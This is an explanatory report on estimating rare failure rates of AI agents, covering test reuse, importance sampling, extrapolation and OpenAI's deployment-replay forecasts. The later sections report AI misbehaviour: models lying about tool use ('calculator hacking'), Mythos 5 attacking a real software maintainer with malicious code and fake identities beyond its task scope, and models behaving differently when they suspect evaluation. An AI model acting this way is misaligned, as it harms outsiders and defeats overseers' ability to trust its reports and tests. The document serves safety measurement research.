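Asking the same grader again adds much less information than asking a different one. In the main tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

Dividing by the sensitivity assumes that the planted violations are as easy to catch as the real ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction goes wrong if graders make more mistakes on riskier material. Crude planted violations, such as payments to an obviously fake company, would make the grader's sensitivity look higher than it is.

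The division gives no upper bound on the violation rate if the grader's sensitivity could be zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurants and cafés. Its automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language model that graded the conversations often detected problems, including trouble with the step where a customer confirms an order. But its scoring sheet had no category for such faults, so it usually recorded them under "brand voice", and the pass/fail check did not use its scores.

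### Corpora of past failures

The formula requires a random sample of the runs that the rate describes, and a corpus of past failures is not one. If the mail agent's 3,000 traces were all old incidents, they could have come from a hundred thousand runs or a hundred million, and we would see zero violations either way.

Kaur supposes that all the harm falls in situations that the test almost never includes but that make up most of real use. The test will then come out clean however many inputs it draws, while the rate in use can be close to 100%. A bound on the rate in use therefore needs some assumption that connects the test inputs to the real ones. Passing a test made of old failures does not imply an even lower rate on ordinary runs, because the old failures are hard in ways the developer has already seen and probably fixed.

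A mixed corpus still supports a bound if the developer knows which traces were drawn at random. If 2,000 of the 3,000 are random draws and 1,000 are old incidents, n is 2,000 and the bound is 0.15%. Oversampling risky runs is also fine, as long as the developer records each run's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for it. Incidents found through customer complaints can't be weighted this way because their chance of selection is unknown.

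### Tuning against the same corpus

Even a random sample no longer supports the bound once the developer has used it to improve the agent. Suppose the first replay of a new version finds 12 violations in 3,000 traces, a rate of 0.4%. The developer reads the 12 traces, adds an instruction for each, and replays the corpus, this time finding no violations. If each instruction fixes only the situation it describes, the agent's violation rate on new mail is still close to 0.4%, though the formula would put it below 0.1%. The formula assumes that the agent does not depend on the sample, but the developer wrote the new instructions in response to it.

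Trying many versions causes a milder problem, which is easy to correct if the developer lists the versions before looking at any results. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing, so at least one of 20 such agents might well pass by luck. Dividing α by 20 allows for this and raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.20%. The correction does not cover versions that the developer writes in response to earlier results.

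Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how to handle this second case by counting the bits of information the developer has seen. If everything the developer has seen fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, each leading to one next version. The chance of a misleading pass is then at most 2^k times the chance for a version fixed in advance.

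How much the bound weakens depends on the feedback. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version passed and stops at the first pass. Every version tested before the current one must then have failed, so the 20 versions could have been listed in advance, and the bound is again 0.20%. But reporting that 12 traces failed, and which ones, takes about 121 bits. After one such report, the guaranteed bound for the next version is about 2.9%, and reading the failed traces reveals still more information. If the developer assumes that the new instructions made nothing worse, the first replay gives a better bound, because 12 violations in 3,000 traces put the old version's rate below about 0.65%.

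Evidence from machine learning suggests that reusing a test set often does much less damage than the theory allows. Earlier studies, summarized in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), found that improvements on much-used test sets largely carried over to new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also describes the empirical evidence as reassuring. But those studies measured accuracy, and small errors matter more when the rate being estimated is 0.1%.

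In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report figures for an automated version of this kind of tuning. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest land, and the system used the same 2,000 examples to choose which change to keep. When it kept whichever change scored best, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The final program's accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, and its score on the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a classifier, but for the mail agent it would be more than four times the whole bound.

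Their remedy, called REUSE, reveals only which change won, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no false improvements and ended with about the same real gain. A simpler correction that ignored the effect of feedback also accepted none, but with 2,000 examples it was so strict that it gained only 2.35 points. Dwork and colleagues had proposed a similar method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden test set and stops once it has used up a fixed budget. Their better-known method, Thresholdout, returns averages with added noise and is poorly suited to violation rates. Its guarantee would require at least 4.8 million examples for averages accurate to within 0.1 percentage points.

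The mail agent's developer can apply the same idea with two corpora. Anyone may read the first, which is for debugging, tune against it and add old failures to it. The second is a fresh random sample of 3,000 traces that nobody on the team reads. The developer decides in advance how many versions may be tested on it and learns only whether each one passed. Allowing up to 100 attempts instead of one raises the bound on the violation rate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. If a version fails and the team needs to know why, the developer moves the hidden traces to the debugging corpus and draws a new sample.

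## Estimating violations too rare to appear in the corpus

Suppose the mail agent pays an unapproved account once in 50,000 runs. At 10,000 runs a day, it would make such a payment about every five days. It would still pass the developer's test 94% of the time. Ruling out such a rate by counting alone would take about 150,000 runs without a violation.

Two families of methods, extrapolation and importance sampling, can estimate rates this low with fewer runs. Extrapolation starts from near-failures, situations where the agent behaved properly but might not have, and assumes that the rarest situations continue the trend of those in the test. Importance sampling draws runs from situations where violations are likely, then corrects the estimate for that selection. It assumes that the sample covers every important way of failing.

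### Extrapolation from near-failures

A single run shows only whether the agent overstepped that time. Two prefixes can both produce clean runs even if the agent would overstep once in 20 runs from one and once in a billion from the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this underlying chance the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that the model's output for a given query shows a certain behaviour. A developer can estimate it by sampling many outputs for the same query. If the behaviour consists of one exact piece of text, the developer can calculate the probability directly from the model's word probabilities, even when the behaviour is far too rare to appear in the samples.

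Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include one with an even higher probability. Jones and colleagues forecast how fast the highest probability rises as the set grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that, say, one query in 100,000 should exceed.

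The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line here. Elicitation scores are not guaranteed to follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, and then check how accurate the resulting predictions are.

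Suppose the developer measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prefixes. In the worst 1%, the agent has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of making an unauthorised payment, and in the worst 0.1%, at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. As the prefixes become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues along a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. One prefix in 100,000 would then give the agent at least a 1.7% chance of making an unauthorised payment.

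Averaging over the whole fitted curve gives a violation rate of roughly 1 in 750,000. More than nine-tenths of that rate comes from the worst 0.1% of prefixes. A test set of 1,000 contains about one such prefix, so the estimate is almost entirely extrapolation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The behaviour was producing a fixed sentence that contained one piece of harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

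The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed the tenfold range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating.

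Forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5, when Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. These cases were easier, though, because a few hundred answers per query are too few to measure a one-in-a-million probability.

The experiment that came closest to testing agents used multiple-choice questions. A model was given various standing instructions and chose between an acceptable action and one that sought power or avoided shutdown. The forecasts were accurate here too, but picking an option from a list is very different from making a payment with a software tool.

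All of these tests drew the later queries from the same source as the earlier ones, and none went beyond three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their behaviour or attackers who adjust to the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) adds that a trend across prompts may reflect how the prompt set was built more than how the model behaves in any one situation. If the mail agent's developer wrote most of the corpus from templates, the fitted line might largely describe the templates.

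Extrapolation also fails when a new fault sets in abruptly. If compaction caused Yue's trouble, measuring elicitation probabilities on her short test runs would have produced a smooth trend and a reassuring forecast, because nothing in those runs was a milder form of what happens when the context window fills.

### Sampling where violations are likely

The mail agent's developer may already suspect a weak spot, such as threads in which a supplier's bank details change. Suppose these make up 1% of traffic, and the agent pays without asking in 1 of every 500 such runs. A uniform sample of 3,000 runs would include about 30 of these threads and an expected 0.06 violations. If the developer draws all 3,000 runs from such threads, the expected number is 6.

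Six violations in 3,000 is the rate within those threads only. They make up 1% of traffic, so they add 1 violation per 50,000 runs to the overall rate. A uniform sample would need 300,000 runs to produce six violations on average.

Six is still a small count, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 136,000 to 1 in 23,000. The estimate also depends on bank details changing in 1% of threads. If they change in 3%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 17,000. The developer can check the percentage by counting such threads in ordinary mail logs, without running the agent or the grader.

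The other 99% of traffic is harder to assess because the targeted runs provide no evidence about it. The original clean pass is consistent with a violation rate there of up to about 1 in 1,000. The developer now has a good estimate for one known weakness, but the upper bound on the overall rate is almost unchanged.

Importance sampling extends this arithmetic to any sampling scheme. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in real use and q(x) its probability under the scheme. Each violation in the sample counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs sampled. In the example, every weight is 0.01. The estimate is right on average if every violation that can happen in real use has some chance of being sampled.

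### Learning which inputs fail

A developer who doesn't know where the weak spots are can try to learn them from early failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers, and gave them to three fairly small models. Failures clustered heavily. In one template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of some golf balls were blue.

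Their method tests random versions, then shifts the sampling towards the values that the failing versions share. After ten rounds it estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. In the best case, which was an outlier, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Across the 17 pairings of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold in one of their three settings, and in some pairings there was almost none.

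Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and graded the majority answer, which filters out random slips and leaves the errors that a particular input reliably causes. The 156-fold saving came with 16 votes. With four votes, the same model on the same template showed a saving of only 1.06-fold. An agent normally pays an invoice once, without a vote, so its violations may be much less concentrated on particular inputs.

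Kim and colleagues measured failure rates from about 0.03% to 2.6%, well above the 0.001% implied by the 99.999% reliability in their title. They left out pairings with too few failures for a reliable estimate. They also checked their intervals against a reference built from a billion simulated draws, and reported only estimates whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A developer with a new agent would have no such reference to check against.

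### Making the model fail more often

Choosing inputs doesn't help much if the same input leads to a violation only once in 10,000 runs, when the model happens to start its answer with an unlucky word. To see such cases more often, researchers sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more readily, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same text.

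Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed why one answer per request is too few. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

The researchers made the altered copy by partly removing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples of this copy matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which all 10,000 ordinary answers were harmless, so it doesn't show how the method performs on the rarest failures.

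Their most useful finding for replay is that rewording a request can greatly change its chance of getting a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but for one rewording the chance was 19%. Likewise, a supplier could word an invoice email in the mail agent's corpus in many other ways, and the violation rate for the recorded wording may be a poor guide to the rates for the others.

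Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour to build their copy, which is a problem when nobody has seen any. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model towards a stand-in for the event. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the stand-in could be the delete command alone. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model. Without it, the copy could find one odd way to produce the event and repeat it, missing the ways the original produces it.

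Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events, such as a certain word appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards. Some events had probabilities near one in a billion, which they could verify by adding up the model's own word probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, estimates used only 128 samples after training, and 95% of them typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

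Training the copy takes a lot of compute, so the method saves compute overall only for very rare events. For one sequence of three common words with a rate of about 1 in 400, ordinary sampling used about one-sixtieth as much compute. For sequences like this, the method began to save compute at a rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. For single words rarer than 1 in 10 million, it cut the total compute on GPT-2 by an average factor of more than 800.

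*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines importance sampling with a kind of extrapolation. ALE compares a model before and after training meant to suppress a failure, to find how the training shifted the model's word probabilities. It then amplifies the failure by shifting those probabilities in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures become common. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand ordinary attempts typically produced no failures, but after strong amplification, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

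ALE then estimates the unamplified model's failure rate by assuming that the logarithm of the rate falls linearly as amplification decreases. Word probabilities in the failed attempts give the line's slope at the amplified level. In the test above, the trained model was 5.5 units of amplification away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each unit, it would drop from 12% to about 1 in 58,000. Reweighting the same 1,024 attempts by importance sampling gives a second estimate as a cross-check.

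Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with rates they had counted directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. All of the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one model.

### From single outputs to agent runs

None of these studies tested an agent. They measured single replies, short texts, pieces of code, maths answers and multiple-choice answers. Yang and colleagues cite deleted databases and irreversible payments as motivation, and Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations, but neither team tried its method on a model using tools.

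Long runs make importance sampling much harder because a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes every token of a 2,000-token run just 1% likelier than the original does, the run's weight is about 1 in 440 million. In practice some differences cancel, but the weights can still vary so much that one or two runs determine the whole estimate.

For the mail agent, applying these methods to one decision at a time would be more realistic. The developer could take a prefix that ends with a changed bank account, estimate the chance that the agent's next action is an unauthorised payment, and multiply it by the chance that a run reaches such a point. If 1 run in 100 reaches it and the agent then pays without asking 1 time in 500, the result is again 1 in 50,000.

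Some newer methods automate this division into stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but keeps moving its sampling budget to prefixes that look more likely to end in the rare event. *SCARCE* (2026) also treats a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones.

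Another obstacle is that a company renting its model from a provider usually lacks the access these methods need. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, as does the training in Yang and colleagues' method, and ALE requires the full word probabilities of two versions of the model. The company can still choose which traces to run more often, which is all that the example with changed bank details required.

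### When the sampling misses a failure region

Suppose the mail agent has a further weakness that nobody suspects. In very long threads, which are another 1% of traffic, it loses track of the customer's payment limit and exceeds it in 1 run out of 50. This adds 1 in 5,000 to the violation rate, ten times as much as the changed bank details add. The developer's 3,000 targeted runs contain no such threads, so the estimate stays at 1 in 50,000 with the same confidence interval, although the true rate is about 1 in 4,500. The original clean pass is also weak evidence that the agent lacks these weaknesses, since an agent with both would pass about half the time.

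A common precaution is to mix in some ordinary traffic. Kim and colleagues use shares of 10% to 50%. If 300 of the developer's 3,000 runs come from ordinary traffic, every kind of violation has some chance of appearing, and the estimate is right on average. But those 300 runs would contain only three very long threads and an expected 0.06 violations of the payment limit. About 94% of the time, the developer would see none and report a rate that is far too low. In the remaining cases, a single violation would have a weight of 10 and add 1 in 300 to the estimate, making it far too high.

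Reichherzer and colleagues observed both kinds of error when they moved from short expressions to whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For each target, they calculated coverage, the share of the failures found by direct counting whose code also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows six of their 12 targets. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count (95% interval) |
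|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.020) |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| 12% | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| 90% | 1 in 260 | 5.03 | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) |
| 94% | 1 in 11,000 | 1.86 | 0.80 (0.50 to 1.33) |
| 97% | 1 in 5,300 | 1.88 | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) |

The top row is the most worrying. Reweighting gave an estimate of about 1 in 640,000 for a failure that actually happened once in 8,300 attempts, and the narrow interval made the estimate look precise. In the row below, one rare failure turned up in the sample and made the estimate too high, but the very wide interval at least showed that the estimate was uncertain. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate coverage only because they had counted the failures directly, at great expense, and a developer who could do the same would not need importance sampling.

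The usual diagnostics don't solve this. The effective sample size, for example, checks whether a few runs carry most of the weight, but it is calculated only from runs in the sample, so it can't reflect a way of failing that the sample missed. Yang and colleagues warn that it can look good no matter how much the sample has missed. When they tried the method from Dorman, Gillman and colleagues' *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) on their own word events, it found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, although the true probabilities were known and above zero. Most developers would be suspicious of a result of zero, but they might not question a plausible figure like 1 in 640,000.

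Comparing two estimates that rest on different assumptions can reveal some of these errors. In the top row of the table, extrapolation and reweighting differ by a factor of 100, which is reason not to report the lower figure. In the third row they differ only about threefold, even though both are much too low.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls for methods that estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without finding an input that causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tests an early version on small models. This version extrapolates a probability distribution instead of searching for failures. An estimator like this would avoid the risk that a search overlooks a region, but it would again depend on unseen failures following a pattern that the developer can measure.

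Until such methods work for agents, the mail agent's developer should keep the uniform sample and report both the estimate of 1 in 50,000 for threads with changed bank details and the upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 for everything else. Lowering that bound will take more ordinary runs or a good argument about what those runs could contain.

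## How well replayed traffic has predicted later behaviour

Every estimate for the mail agent so far assumes that an agent behaves in replay as it will in use. A developer can check this by forecasting from replay how often a new model will misbehave, releasing the model, and counting how often it does. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. Most of its forecasts were close, but a few were far too low, and the worst of these involved a tool.

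### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, resamples from a prefix on a large scale. It takes random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write the reply to each. A language-model grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks its real replies. Faults that the grader can't recognise are missing from both counts, so the comparison tests the replay and not the grader.

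The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before that model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20. The team first looked at the outcomes the next day. It then corrected two errors in the figures for rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

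### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. Across 60 category-release pairs, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The high correlation is weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

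Predicting changes from one model to the next is harder. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where they found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the usual tests nine, not much better than chance.

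The main registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would not change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, its error was smaller in eight of 11. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, and so can't tell when to trust the simulation over last month's rate.

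The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worst, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
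| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall in the rate of this behaviour, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. If the mail agent's replay understated violations by a factor of 21, its upper bound of 1 in 1,000 should be about 1 in 50.

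### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can fail because users have started to have different conversations, or because the test environment differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's old conversations, B the rate when it continues its own, and C its actual rate in use. The forecast is A, and its error is:

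A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B use the same model and test environment, so A/B reflects only the change in conversations. B and C use the same model and conversations, so B/C reflects only the change in environment. The two errors can cancel, as when one doubles a forecast and the other halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the calculator hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The team suspects that the test generated replies through different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed the problem.

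The mail agent's developer can run the same check before any upgrade by replaying recent traffic with the current model and comparing the results with what it did in real use. If neither the replay nor the real traffic contains a violation, the comparison shows very little, so the developer should compare a more common behaviour that uses the same tools, such as how often the agent asks the owner before paying.

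Changes in the conversations mattered less in OpenAI's study, but the releases were only months apart and all the traffic was ordinary chat. Usage also drifts while the model stays the same. In the median category, the fault rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although some of this variation may come from OpenAI editing the model's standing instructions. The team sampled from long periods and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. A payments agent has a reason to keep some older traces as well, because last month's mail may contain no year-end invoices. Old traces also can't show what customers will ask for once the agent gains a new tool.

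### What the forecasts cannot detect

OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would turn up in about one in ten simulations of a million conversations.

New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected, because somebody has to notice them. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its automated audit would catch any new fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new faults, finding none rules out rates above roughly 1 in 35,000. If the audit were certain to catch every occurrence, finding none would rule out rates above about 1 in 230,000. The only direct evidence that the audit works on simulated replies is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found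 it before release, but the team established this in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

To try the method on agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees of Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model simulated the tools. It had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

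To measure realism, the team showed a second model one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. The second model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids. With all four aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell them apart. However, a simulated result can be convincing and still be wrong.

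The better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The team then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but the published results don't include GPT-5.5's actual rates. The study therefore shows that the simulated environment can reproduce a known model's behaviour, but not that forecasts for a new agent are accurate, particularly if the agent takes a different path from the recorded run and leaves the simulator with less to copy.

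### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free use of older models. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

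Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of only 3.6 across eight misalignment categories, which is surprisingly good for traffic two or three years out of date. Replaying it even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They put the errors there at about 37 times those elsewhere. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, but a separate statistical test also found a significant gap. The gap is probably because WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

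### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, a larger corpus of recognisable tests only measures its careful behaviour more precisely.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). They also searched that reasoning for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

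| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Replayed traffic is much closer to real traffic than to constructed tests on all three measures. The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Constructed tests also differ a lot. The 26.8% rate combines 15 tests, and nearly all of it comes from one about sabotaging a safety evaluation. Eight of the tests had a rate of zero.

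This is a reason to prefer real threads to invented ones for the mail agent, since the model may recognise invented threads as tests from their tidy wording or repeated names. The measurements come from ordinary chat, though, and from a model continuing its own conversations. Searching the model's reasoning also misses any awareness of being tested that it doesn't write down.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

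The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has studied unauthorised actions more directly, after some happened during its own tests. In July 2026, it ran seven models on a security challenge in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had real internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

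Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) as affected. The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, though the model also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

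The institute had routinely allowed internet access in such tests. It says the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it was too slow to reconsider as capabilities grew. Experience with older models was a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do with the same access.

### Replays of the incident

In October, the institute published a set of replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the summary that compaction had produced just before the attack on the software project. The summary misleadingly described real people as "personas", so they made its wording neutral and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the challenge. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, the researchers asked it whether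 an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their behavior was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

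These replays start when an attack is already under way, so they don't show how often a fresh run gets that far. They do show that asking a model about its permissions is no substitute for running it. The mail agent may correctly tell its developer that it isn't allowed to pay a changed account, and still make the payment halfway through a task.

The institute wrote 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often models attack in other situations. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and named the permitted target. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they did not.

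| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
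| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack an easier target, and a more capable successor might attack the same one. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before they were due to end.

### What lower rates in newer models show

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better on these challenges, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

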